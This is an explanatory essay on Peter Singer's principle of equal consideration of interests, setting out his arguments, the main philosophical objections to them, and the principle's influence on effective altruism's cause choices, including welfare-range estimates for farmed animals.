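# Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests

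## What does the principle require, and how does Singer argue for it?

The principle of equal consideration of interests is the claim in moral philosophy that like interests deserve equal weight, whoever holds them. An interest is something that makes a being's life go better or worse for it, such as relief from pain, and two interests are alike when meeting either would benefit its holder by the same amount. The principle's best-known defender is Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher born in 1946. The entry on him in the Cambridge Dictionary of Philosophy, *Singer, Peter*, singles out his systematic application and defense of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. Singer has used the principle to argue against racism, against factory farming and for giving far more to people in extreme poverty. Effective altruists, who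 use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources, take a good deal from those arguments.

### Equal weight and equal treatment

Singer sets out the principle in *Practical Ethics*, a textbook he first published in 1979 and revised in 1993 and 2011. In the second edition's opening chapters, *About Ethics* and *Equality and Its Implications*, he reaches it through a puzzle. Nearly everyone now agrees that all humans are equal, yet humans differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and depth of feeling. The American philosopher John Rawls based equality on the capacity for a sense of justice, which he thought people share equally once they pass a threshold, much as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Singer objects that infants and some people with intellectual disabilities lack that capacity, and nobody who believes in human equality means to exclude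 them.

Singer agrees that differences in ability don't follow lines of race or sex, but he thinks this fact is too weak a basis for equality. He imagines a society that gives everyone an intelligence test and makes those who score below 100 the slaves of those who score above 125. Its classes would match real differences between people, so someone who based equality on facts about ability could not object to them. He concludes that equality is "a basic ethical principle, not an assertion of fact." The encyclopedia entry *Equality, Moral and Social* similarly interprets Thomas Jefferson's "all men are created equal" as a prescription about how to treat or consider people.

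If an act would affect only X and Y, and X would lose more than Y would gain, the principle implies that it is better not to do it, even if the person choosing cares more about Y. "An interest is an interest," as Singer puts it. He compares the principle to a pair of scales that tips towards the stronger interest, or towards several interests that together outweigh a smaller number, regardless of whose interests they are. After an earthquake, a rescuer might treat an injured doctor first because she can then help others, but her own pain counts no more than anyone else's similar pain.

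This is enough to condemn the slave society. People's interests in food, friendship, freedom from pain and running their own lives do not depend on their test scores, and slavery harms the slaves far more than it benefits the owners. Ability matters only where it changes what someone has an interest in. For example, early lessons in advanced mathematics may be good for one child and pointless for another.

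Giving equal weight to people's interests often leads to treating them unequally. In Singer's example, a rescuer with two doses of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Equal treatment would mean giving them one dose each. Singer gives no figures, but suppose the crushed leg hurts at 9 on a ten-point scale and the gash at 2. The first dose for the crushed leg would reduce that pain to 6 and the second would reduce it to 2, while one dose for the gash would reduce its pain to 0. One dose each would relieve 5 points of pain in total, and giving both to the person in agony would relieve 7, so the rescuer should give that person both. Each victim's pain counts equally, point for point, but they have unequal interests in the second dose, which would relieve 4 points of pain for one and 2 for the other.

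In this case, unequal treatment also leaves the two victims closer to equal. The principle often has this effect because most goods do more for people who have little. For example, an extra fifty grams of rice a day matters a great deal to someone living on two hundred grams and hardly at all to someone with a kilo. The principle therefore usually favors a more equal distribution of income. But the more equal outcome is a by-product. Singer also describes a case in which the principle widens the gap between two injured people, and he calls the principle only a "minimal principle of equality."

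### Which beings have interests

Singer's condition for moral consideration is sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. Singer (1974), *All Animals Are Equal*, gives the standard illustration. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone cannot suffer and so has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. The reasoning is that if a thing cannot feel anything as better or worse, nothing can be good or bad for it, so it has no interests to consider.

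In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek use "sentient" to mean capable of pleasure or pain. A mosquito senses blood and a plant senses light, but neither fact settles whether the mosquito or the plant feels anything. The article also corrects a sentence from *The Point of View of the Universe*, their 2014 book about the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. They had written that the duty of impartial benevolence by itself extends to all sentient beings. They now say that, strictly, it extends to whatever beings are capable of having a good at all. If the only thing of value were autonomous action by moral agents, impartial benevolence would cover only moral agents.

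I take this to be an important concession, though they make it in passing.

Singer's boundary at sentience comes from a theory of what is valuable, so someone could accept that similar interests deserve equal weight and still dispute that boundary.

The principle gives equal weight to equal pain, but it allows that killing some beings is worse than killing others. A given pain is as bad for a mouse as for a human, while the harm of death depends on the future a being could have had or wanted. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer allows that it is worse to kill an adult human who is self-aware and has plans than to kill a mouse, but he rejects drawing the boundary of the right to life at the boundary of our species. The philosopher Eric Mack, reviewing the first edition of *Practical Ethics* in *Reason* ("Utilitarian Problems"), identifies two grounds for the difference: self-conscious beings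 can want to go on living, and they can live in fear of a policy of killing them. Newborn infants can do neither, so Singer accepts that killing an infant is not in itself as wrong as killing an adult, a view that has provoked much of the public hostility to his work.

### An older idea than Singer's

The phrase "equal consideration of interests" predates Singer's *Practical Ethics*, though online accounts sometimes credit him with coining it there. The political philosopher Stanley Benn used it in the title of his 1967 essay "Egalitarianism and the Equal Consideration of Interests", and the idea is much older. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham, in the eighteenth century, have held that each counts for one and none for more than one. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

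Singer was also not the first to count animals. Bentham had asked whether they can suffer, and Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. Benn, however, applied equal consideration only to humans. He thought that anyone who fed a hungry dog before a hungry baby would be morally defective, and that a dog's interests could not be weighed equally with a person's. Egalitarians like Benn were already using the principle to explain human equality, and Singer argued in the chapter *Equality for Animals?* that anyone who accepts it for humans has no good reason to limit it to them. So his contribution was less a new principle than a demand for consistency, addressed to people who were not utilitarians. Tamas Pataki judged Singer's work as a whole similarly in the Australian Book Review in 2001, writing that its materials come from Bentham, Sidgwick and Singer's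 Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, and that its originality lies in applying them.

### The argument from the universal point of view

Why accept the principle in the first place? Singer's argument in *About Ethics* runs roughly as follows.

1. To justify an act ethically, a person has to give reasons that hold from a universal point of view. When Macbeth admits that only ambition moves him to kill Duncan, he has not offered a weak ethical justification; he has offered none.
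2. From that point of view, a person's own interests cannot count for more than anyone else's simply because they are that person's own.
3. Now take someone who has gathered fruit and has not yet begun to think ethically. All that bears on whether to share it is how each option would affect the gatherer's own interests.
4. Once the gatherer thinks ethically, the interests of everyone affected take the place of the gatherer's own.
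5. So the gatherer must weigh them all and do whatever is most likely to maximise the interests of those affected.

The claim about the pre-ethical gatherer is less cynical than it sounds, because Singer counts as an interest anything a person desires, unless it clashes with the person's other desires. A wish to feed one's sister is therefore one of one's own interests. He also says that the duty to maximise holds "at some level" of moral reasoning. He does not think people should calculate consequences for every decision, and a general practice of sharing fruit might leave everyone hungrier if it led some people to stop gathering.

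In 1993 Singer thought this argument gave a "persuasive, although not conclusive" reason for a broadly utilitarian position, since rights, justice and the sanctity of life can also be universal in the required sense. He put the burden of proof on those who want to go beyond that position. Singer (2011) is even more cautious in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, where he writes only that ethics "points towards" the act with the best consequences and adds fairness to the list of universal ideals.

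The caution is warranted, because it takes much more argument to get from "mine does not count for more because it is mine" to "maximise the total." Mack's review challenges the first step of that argument. He points out that a doctrine giving everyone the same permission to favor their own projects gives nobody a special status. Egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own long-term interest, is universal in this way, and so is a theory of natural rights. Universality therefore does not establish even a utilitarian starting point.

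The third edition contains what amounts to an answer, though Singer does not address it to Mack. Suppose the finder of a fruit tree claims a right to the fruit. If that is only a preference for a society with such rights, it is weighed along with everyone else's preferences. If it is more than a preference, the finder must give a moral argument for it. This is a fair challenge to someone who can offer only a preference. But the claim that we ought to add up everyone's preferences is also more than a preference, so it needs an argument too. Singer says that preference utilitarianism makes few metaphysical assumptions, since we all know what preferences are, but knowing what they are doesn't show that we ought to add them up.

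Giving up all favoritism towards oneself does not by itself commit a person to maximizing total benefit. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 units of benefit and Ben none, and another gives them 4 each. The rule "produce the greatest total" selects the first, and "do the best for whoever ends up with least" selects the second. Both rules are impartial in the thin sense that swapping Ann and Ben would not change the verdict, and so are many others. Singer's own two-person formulation requires more. According to it, an act is worse whenever X loses more than Y gains. This already compares totals, so his definition includes a good part of utilitarianism.

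### Hare's influence and Huemer's objection

Singer's adding-up of interests draws partly on Hare, whose influence on the book's ethical foundations he acknowledges in the preface. For Hare, to say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every similar case, including those in which the speaker is on the receiving end. A creditor who thinks he ought to have his debtor jailed must be willing to prescribe jail for himself if he were the debtor, with the debtor's preferences. Someone who considers every position in this way ends up treating everyone's preferences as if they were their own, and a person whose own preferences conflict will normally choose the greatest satisfaction on balance. This reasoning treats many people's interests like one person's. Rawls objected that the interests belong to separate people: when I skip lunch for a better dinner, I get the dinner, but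 someone who loses out in the utilitarian sum may get nothing.

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that the logic of moral language was enough to establish utilitarianism. In *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, Singer (1990) agreed that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel us to become utilitarians, but argued that Hare could use some of Mackie's own arguments to fill the gap and still reach utilitarianism.

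In *Singer's Unstable Metaethics*, published in the 2009 collection *Peter Singer Under Fire*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer raises a different worry, about the authority of the whole argument. The early Singer leaned towards non-cognitivism, on which moral statements express attitudes or commands and are neither true nor false, and towards David Hume's view that a person's reasons for acting all depend on that person's desires. Huemer asks why anyone should heed the argument if these views are correct. "Animals merit equal consideration" would express an equal desire that animals and humans flourish, which Singer probably lacks and most of his readers certainly lack. Appealing to consistency won't help much either, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, but on this view inconsistent desires can't be mistaken.

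Singer replied in the same volume that following his arguments and giving away almost everything is not irrational, but that reason doesn't require it either. This position is coherent, but it has a serious drawback, because it lets a person decline to take up the universal point of view without making any mistake. Huemer is probably a little unfair on consistency, since Hare's prescriptions carry logical commitments that a mere expression of feeling does not. Still, those commitments bind only people who make moral judgments.

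### From preferences to happiness

Singer has since changed his mind about much of this. In the preface to the 2011 edition, he said that reading a draft by the British philosopher Derek Parfit had made him more willing to entertain, "although not yet embrace," the idea of objective ethical truths. Camosy (2012), in *Singer's shift?*, quotes him as saying in May 2011 that he no longer held Hume's view of practical reason. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, he and de Lazari-Radek later defended Sidgwick's position that reason can grasp impartial benevolence as a moral truth, which is roughly what Huemer had recommended.

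The new foundation brings a new argument, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) had already sketched in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Evolution would have given us a strong sense that we have special reason to look after ourselves and our kin, whether or not we do, because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. But it would not have given us a concern for strangers who can do nothing in return. So when we find on reflection that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, natural selection does not explain the belief well, which makes it less suspect.

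Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, objected that evolution does not favor pure egoism either. It favors helping relatives, so egoism should survive the test equally well. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that looking after oneself nearly always helps to pass on one's genes, while sacrificing for strangers nearly always makes that less likely. That seems right, but it only gives a reason to trust one intuition more than another. It falls well short of showing that all reasons for action are impartial, and they themselves call the argument "persuasive but not decisive."

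Singer also changed his view of what should be weighed. *Practical Ethics* uses preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences, while his later books defend hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and pain. The two views differ on a case where someone's partner is unfaithful and the secret never comes out, because a strong preference goes unmet but the person feels no worse. In the 2011 edition, Singer was already considering arguments for both. People badly want to win the lottery, but big winners are not much happier once the elation fades, which suggests that happiness was what they cared about. On the other hand, a poet might knowingly choose a less happy life in order to write great poems. Singer was most troubled by whether creating a new being can make up for the death of another, and he no longer trusted preference utilitarianism alone to answer that question.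 The demand for equal weight is unaffected, since a hedonist and a preference utilitarian can disagree about what the poet's interests are and still agree that they count as much as anyone else's.

### Accepting the principle without utilitarianism

A person who is not a utilitarian can accept the principle, provided it concerns how much interests weigh and is not the whole test of right and wrong. Parfit (1997) lists the belief that everyone's interests deserve equal weight, along with equality before the law, among the kinds of equality that most people believe in. Someone who believes in rights can give an innocent man's suffering the same weight as anyone else's and still refuse to frame him to stop a crime wave, even if framing him would prevent more suffering overall. That person cannot accept the two-person formulation as a complete guide to action, because it does not allow the refusal.

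Equal consideration and the duty to maximise differ even when only one person is affected. Brad Hooker, a critic of *The Point of View of the Universe*, gave the example of someone who picks the sorbet flavor she likes less. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that if no one else gains by it, she has done something wrong, "not very wrong, of course, but still wrong." They admit that many people will find this absurd. Those people are objecting to the duty to maximise rather than to equal consideration, since only one person's interests are involved and nobody has discounted them.

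## Are there good reasons to give like interests unequal weight?

Many people reject equal weight itself, not only the duty to maximise, most often because they believe a human's pain matters more than a pig's. Singer's reply starts from the premise that humans are equals, which nearly all of these people also believe.

### From human equality to animals

Because humans differ in every ability, Singer understands human equality as a rule about how to weigh interests. The rule depends only on interests, so it also covers any animal that has them.

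People usually resist this last step by arguing that humans can reason, use language and think about themselves. In an exchange of letters, *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner* (Singer and Posner, 2001), Singer told Posner, an American judge, that no baby under three months old can do these things, and that some people with severe brain damage never will. Nobody thinks we may raise these people for food in crowded sheds or test household cleaners on them, yet we do both to animals that reason better than they do. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases.

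The argument that babies will later learn to reason does not cover people who never will. It also doesn't help much to say that these people belong to a species whose members normally reason. The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson replies in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* (1993) that it is more reasonable to treat a being according to its own properties than according to the norm for its group. He concedes that his argument has no force against anyone who is also willing to discriminate against disabled humans.

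The comparison shows that reason and language do not separate all humans from all animals. Its bigger weakness is that someone can still answer that being human is itself what counts.

### Kagan's dilemma and deserved suffering

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, where speciesism means giving the interests of one species more weight than the like interests of another because of species. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), Kagan explains why he came to doubt the charge, and his main objection concerns the word "like".

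In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, François Jaquet imagines that Hugh, a human, benefits from listening to Chopin exactly as much as Pete, a pig, benefits from wallowing in mud. If "like" means equal in size, the principle gives these two interests the same weight. But Kagan describes two prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long, one innocent and the other justly imprisoned for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more. If they are right, interests of equal size do not always deserve equal weight, and the principle, read this way, is false.

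Suppose instead that "like" means alike in every morally relevant way. The prisoners then pose no problem for the principle, because guilt can be a relevant difference. But species might be a relevant difference too, so a speciesist can accept the principle and go on favoring Hugh. To rule that out, Singer would have to assume that species is irrelevant, which is what he set out to prove.

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued the principle, which is about interests of equal size. He thinks the principle can explain why we should punish the guilty, because punishment deters crime and the interests of possible future victims also count. Jaquet objects that this doesn't answer Kagan's question, which was whether deserved pain matters less, not whether we should punish people.

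Jaquet is right about this. If a prison doctor has one painkiller and two prisoners in equal pain, one guilty and one innocent, and no one outside will ever learn who got it, deterrence doesn't matter. The principle lets the doctor toss a coin, while someone who believes in desert would say the innocent prisoner should get the pill.

So Singer has to deny that desert affects how much pain matters. Persson supports this denial by arguing that nobody deserves anything. He reasons that what we do on purpose comes from our desires and abilities, which trace back to genes and early surroundings that we did nothing to bring about. If some of our choices have no cause, we did not bring those about either. Many philosophers would reject this argument because they think a man can deserve blame for a cruel choice without having created his own character.

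If people can deserve to suffer, the principle is false as Singer states it. But this gives little support to speciesism, because pigs have done nothing to deserve suffering. Someone who discounts only deserved suffering must still give a pig's pain its full weight.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Jaquet also argues that Singer begs the question even on his own reading of "like". Speciesists, by definition, give some interests more weight than others of the same size, so they reject the principle from the start. Singer therefore needs independent support for it, which human equality was supposed to provide. But a narrower rule, that like interests of all *humans* deserve equal weight, explains human equality just as well and fits much better with the common belief that only humans are equal. To get from the narrower rule to the wider one, Singer needs the premise that species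 makes no difference, which is his conclusion.

Singer could appeal to the universal point of view. In *About Ethics* he writes that nobody can justify an ethical principle in relation to a "partial or sectional group." But he and the speciesist disagree about whether humanity is a sectional group, as a race is, or the whole of the moral community. The objection therefore succeeds, but only against Singer's argument. Jaquet, himself a utilitarian, suspects that speciesism is indeed wrong because it violates equal consideration.

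Jaquet proposes a different argument to use against non-utilitarians. Its first premise is that we should give equal weight to the like interests of beings that differ only in "merely biological" properties, meaning features of the body, such as skin color, that entail nothing about the mind. Its second premise is that species is the only thing separating all humans from all other animals, and that species is merely biological. Jaquet borrows an illustration from the American philosopher James Rachels, who discussed a science-fiction story about a teacher from Mars whose mind is just like a human's. His pupils on Earth mistreat him because his body is different, which is plainly wrong.

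The prisoner case is not a counterexample to this premise, since guilt is not a biological property. The premise also allows parents to favor their children, as long as they do so because they raised them. Jaquet asks us to imagine a couple with one biological and one adopted child. It seems wrong for them to favor the biological child just because of the biological tie.

This is a better argument than Singer's, but it works only against people who discount pain for merely biological reasons. The Martian has a human mind and an ordinary pig does not, so someone could accept the argument and still discount Pete's pain because Pete cannot reason or make plans. Singer would reply that some humans cannot reason either, and Kagan has an answer to that.

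### Kagan's modal personism

Kagan thinks that most of us are not speciesists. The Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* describes a lecture in which he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody considers less important for that reason. Kagan thinks we give extra weight to persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. He thinks we also give some extra weight to beings who *could have been* persons. A woman whose brain developed abnormally could have been a person in this sense if her brain had developed normally, while a dog with similar mental abilities could not. Kagan calls this view modal personism, where "modal" means having to do with possibility. He is not confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

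Jeff McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that Kagan's category includes beings who could have been persons but no longer can be, and leaves out those who still can become persons. A baby born without most of its brain would qualify but a healthy newborn would not, and McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the first baby has the higher status. If Kagan widened the category to include anyone who may yet become a person, a late-term fetus would seem to count for more than a severely disabled adult with similar mental capacities, because the fetus is closer to being a person. Dogs might qualify too if scientists found a way to enhance a dog's brain gradually until the dog became a person, and the view would then no longer single out humans as special.

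It is also hard to see why the life a woman might have had should make her toothache matter more now. But if modal personism were true, it would undermine the principle and its extension to animals more than any other view discussed here, since a dog's pain would count for less than a person's equally bad pain.

### Do the worse off have a stronger claim?

In the second chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer describes two earthquake victims. A has already lost a leg and is about to lose a toe from the other foot, while B is in danger of losing a leg. There are only enough medical supplies to treat one of them. Singer gives no figures, but suppose that losing a leg reduces a person's well-being by 100 units and losing a toe reduces it by 5.

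| Choice | A's losses | B's losses | Total loss | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | leg and toe (105) | leg (100) | 205 | 5 |
| Treat A | leg (100) | leg (100) | 200 | 0 |
| Treat B | leg and toe (105) | nothing (0) | 105 | 105 |

Treating A saves 5 units and treating B saves 100, so the principle favors B, who was better off to begin with. A's earlier loss does not count, because the supplies cannot restore A's leg. Goods usually do more for people who have less, but that does not favor A here, because the supplies can save only A's toe.

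Persson allows that treating B may be the right decision. But he is troubled that the principle favors the better-off person whenever that person would gain even slightly more, however large the gap between the two. If a rescuer could give 10 units of benefit to someone in misery or 10.1 to someone who is thriving, the principle would favor the thriving person. Persson finds it strange that a principle of *equality* should have this implication. He thinks justice requires lives to be as equal in value as possible, since nobody deserves a better life than anyone else. He balances justice against benevolence, because equality alone could be achieved just as well by making happy people miserable. He admits that he cannot prove a crucial premise, that only desert could make unequal lives just.

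Singer already answers in *Practical Ethics* that anything more than his minimal principle would be difficult to justify, especially in cases like the leg-and-toe case. But that case doesn't settle the matter, because a rescuer would have to multiply A's benefits by more than 20 to favor A. Someone who counted them double would still treat B, but would help the miserable person in the closer case.

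Jaquet suspects that the intuition behind such multipliers comes from a confusion. Extra rice or money is worth less the more one has, and people may be applying this to well-being itself, where it makes no sense because 10 units of well-being are 10 units for anyone. This could explain part of the intuition, but someone can understand the point and still think that helping the miserable is more urgent.

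If the interests of the worse off deserve more weight, like interests do not always deserve equal weight and the principle is false. Persson's own view threatens the principle less. He treats equality as a separate value alongside total benefit, so he can give like interests equal weight and deny only that we should always maximise total benefit. Neither view gives a reason to leave out animals. Hens in cramped cages are very badly off, so priority for the worse off would give their interests more weight, and Persson himself extends his demand for equality to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

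### Family

Nearly everyone thinks that a mother should care more about her own child than about a stranger's. In *Rich and Poor*, a later chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer asks which parents could give away their last bowl of rice while their children starved. He says this would seem unnatural but leaves open whether it would be wrong. He adds that parents in rich countries do not face that choice. Their children have enough to eat and would now like new bikes, so he thinks strangers in need have a stronger claim on the parents' help.

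Singer defends some favoritism. He argues that families look after their members out of affection, and that a large, impersonal bureaucracy would otherwise have to do this work. He also argues that it would be absurd for everyone to feel equally responsible for everyone else. He concludes that we should allow "a small degree of preference for family and community."

This defense depends on separating everyday rules from critical thinking, a distinction Singer takes from Hare. In daily life, a father should look after his children without calculating. Critical thinking is for deciding which general rules to adopt, and there everyone's interests count equally. A rule that parents should care for their own children passes this test because children do better under it.

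The defense gets the ordinary cases right, but many parents would say it gives the wrong reason. If public nurseries turned out to raise children slightly better than families do, Singer's justification would disappear, but few parents would conclude that their own children had lost their special claim on them.

Singer could adopt a weaker principle, that like interests matter equally in themselves, while allowing that a father owes his daughter extra consideration because she is his. Jaquet points out that a speciesist could then say humans have no higher status than pigs but owe one another extra consideration as fellow humans. So if special duties to family are basic, equal consideration cannot be a complete guide to what each of us should do, and its extension to animals is less secure too. The case for helping the very poor is much safer, because even if a father gave his son's wish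 for a bike ten times as much weight, it would still matter less than another child's need for food.

### Loyalty to one's own species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended something close to this speciesist position in his essay "The Human Prejudice." Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains and defends Williams's reasoning. Williams thought it was enough that humans matter more *to us*. Critics of speciesism, he said, suppose that anyone who favors humans must believe that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe, but he thought that no such point of view exists or is needed. He also thought that the alternatives were no better justified. If sentience matters because we care about it, then humanity can matter for the same reason.

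Williams imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought humans could reasonably resist out of loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic group might resist a more powerful group that wanted to absorb it. People who reject that loyalty might have to side with the aliens.

Posner appealed to a similar loyalty in his letters to Singer. Suppose a dog is about to bite a baby, and the only way to stop it would hurt the dog more than the bite would hurt the baby. Posner thought it would be monstrous to spare the dog. Singer replied that such reactions probably come from our evolutionary history and have no weight as evidence, and that the same reasoning would justify a preference for one's own race. Posner answered that racism, unlike the preference for humans, rests on factual mistakes.

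This answer is weaker than it looks, because someone could know all the facts about other races and still prefer his own, and knowing them would not make his preference any better. Group loyalty therefore needs further defense before it can justify anything. Williams himself was well aware of the lies and violence that go with ethnic loyalty.

Williams also criticised the impartial observer whom some utilitarians imagine, a figure who takes on all the suffering in the world. He thought such an observer would find this an unendurable nightmare and want to destroy the planet. Singer replied in 2009 that his theory counts pleasures as well as pains, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect this result. Grau answered that anyone who felt so much suffering would find little consolation in the pleasures. But equal consideration does not require anyone to feel everyone's pleasures and pains;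 a judge, for example, can weigh two people's claims fairly without living through either of their lives.

If Williams is right, his argument weakens the principle only as it applies to animals, since loyalty to humanity gives no reason to count some humans for less than others. Even there, the argument's effect is limited. Williams thought we have reason to extend our sympathies to animals, and Grau, who doesn't try to say how much being human should count, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing."

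The American philosopher Eva Kittay objects to Singer's comparisons between disabled humans and animals. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cannot speak. The philosopher Alice Crary describes a public debate in 2008 in which Singer pressed Kittay to say which of Sesha's capacities made her the moral equal of other humans. Kittay thinks we see what human beings are worth by engaging with and caring for them, and that their worth does not depend on passing a test of ability. In *Whose Convenience?*, Kittay and Kittay similarly complain that philosophers who base dignity on rationality have made "a single yardstick" for all the world's creatures.

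The objection to measuring moral standing by individual capacities does not count against equal consideration, which gives Sesha's pain the same weight as a philosopher's. But it does apply to Singer's views about the value of lives. *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. Crary adds that the Nazis used such comparisons to justify murdering 200,000 psychiatric patients. In a later exchange, Singer conceded that his views may disadvantage cognitively disabled people, and pointed to the trillion or more vertebrates on which humans inflict suffering each year. Crary considers this reply irrelevant because it does not explain why moral standing should depend on individual capacities.

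The two sides also disagree about how far to trust a firm moral conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Kittay would deny that any argument should persuade us to permit painful experiments on people who cannot consent, while Singer gives such convictions no presumptive authority. This is awkward for Singer because the argument from marginal cases depends on his readers' certainty that it would be wrong to treat disabled people as we treat farm animals. He can reply that he is only showing them an inconsistency, but Kittay is not inconsistent, since she never claimed that humans matter because of what they can do. Her objection weakens Singer's argument for counting animals equally but does not refute his conclusion. Crary, who sides with Kittay, is a vegan and argues that animals also matter as the kinds of creatures they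 are and do not rank below humans.

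## How does the principle affect which causes effective altruists choose?

The principle's influence on charitable giving began with an essay Singer wrote several years before *Practical Ethics*. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by giving so little to help them. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, but donors had given a total of about £65 million.

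### Distance and famine

Singer argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offers a weaker version, which requires us to act only when we could prevent something very bad and would give up nothing morally significant. In his example, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in would muddy the passerby's clothes, which hardly matters next to the child's life. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the person in danger is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, because any principle of impartiality rules out discriminating against people "merely because" they are far from us.

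Distance can still matter by affecting how much good a donation does, though it doesn't change how much the recipient's interests count. Singer allowed that we may know better what a neighbor needs, which would be a reason to help the neighbor first. He thought that fast transport and expert relief workers had largely removed this reason by 1971.

The principle makes a great difference to donors because help costs much less in some places than in others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction to its ideas, governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in the poorest countries save a child's life for about $5,500. At that rate, $1 million could save about 180 children.

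This gap is so large that Singer's conclusion about famine doesn't depend on giving everyone's interests equal weight. Suppose a donor valued a compatriot's life fifty times as much as a foreigner's, and could save lives at home only at the government's price. Bednets would still do more than three times as much good for the same money, even by that donor's weighting.

### What effective altruists took from Singer

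The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, led the drafting of the movement's most widely endorsed definition. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) tentatively understands the good that effective altruists try to do as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Effective altruists should therefore be open to working on any problem, whether malaria or factory farming, and should choose the one where they can do the most good without violating anyone's rights.

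MacAskill also gives a more precise version of this impartiality, in which two possible worlds with the same inhabitants are equally good if the same levels of wellbeing occur in both, no matter who has which level. This is only the thin kind of impartiality from the example of Ann and Ben, so people who care about equality can accept it, whereas Singer's two-person formulation favors the larger total.

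MacAskill's definition is less clear about animals. Suppose that in one world a woman has a wellbeing of 5 and a pig has 2, and in another the woman has 2 and the pig has 5. Under his precise statement of the definition, these worlds are equally good, which disregards species as strictly as Singer ever does. Yet he also writes that the definition allows "different views of how to weight the wellbeing of different creatures." The two statements are consistent if he means disagreements about how much wellbeing a pig has, but they conflict if he means that a pig's wellbeing may count for less than the same amount of a woman's.

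Other statements of the movement's values also differ in how they describe equal consideration. Its front page, *Turning good intentions into greater impact*, states that everyone deserves equal consideration wherever they live and whatever their wealth, ethnicity, age, gender, ability or religion. The list omits species, though the page displays Singer's *Animal Liberation Now* alongside his famine essay. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* includes animals only in a bracket that begins "less confidently." Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Our Values* comes closest to Singer's wording, recommending giving everyone's interests equal weight when trying to do as much good as possible.

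Effective altruist organizations ask for less than Singer does. The Centre for Effective Altruism applies impartiality only to "the resources we choose to devote to altruism," and 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) endorses special concern for the people close to us alongside impartial altruism. Someone who gives away a tenth of her income impartially and spends the rest on herself and her children fully meets the movement's standard. Singer would also question how she spends the other nine tenths.

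The movement's leaders deliberately left this demand out of the definition of effective altruism. MacAskill reports that in a 2015 survey, 80 percent of them thought the definition should not include any duty to make sacrifices. He argues that leaving it out lets people with many different moral views take part. He also argues that Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income, attracted more people by presenting the pledge as an opportunity than as an obligation. Still, in a 2017 survey of effective altruists, 56.5 percent of respondents regarded effective altruism more as a duty and 37.7 percent more as an opportunity, though the respondents were self-selected.

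Singer's principle is one of the sources of effective altruism. MacAskill writes that the leading effective altruist research organisations all count each individual's interests equally in their analyses. But only 52.5 percent of the leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted the definition of effective altruism to include impartiality and a focus on wellbeing, and a quarter were against it. The movement's most distinctive habit is comparing every way of helping with every other. This goes well beyond the famine essay, where Singer was mainly trying to show that people must give.

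### Which interests are alike?

The principle gives like interests the same weight, but donors have to judge which interests are alike. Sometimes a rough judgment is enough. *Effective altruism in depth* reports that about 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms in the United States as through pet shelters. Shelters receive around $5 billion a year, while advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million, so shelters get about 70,000 times as much money per animal. Nobody thinks a dog can suffer 70,000 times as much as a pig, though the difference in funding doesn't prove that an extra dollar would do more good against factory farming.

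Comparing hens with people is much harder. The research organisation Rethink Priorities made the most developed attempt in 2023, when it published estimates of the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to that of humans. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel. A range of 0.5 would mean that the animal's best and worst experiences are about half as intense as ours.

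Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They then listed about a hundred traits that might go with a greater capacity for such feelings, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. One trait was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. They turned the results into numbers using several models, and combined the models by running many random simulations.

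| Species | Median estimate | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

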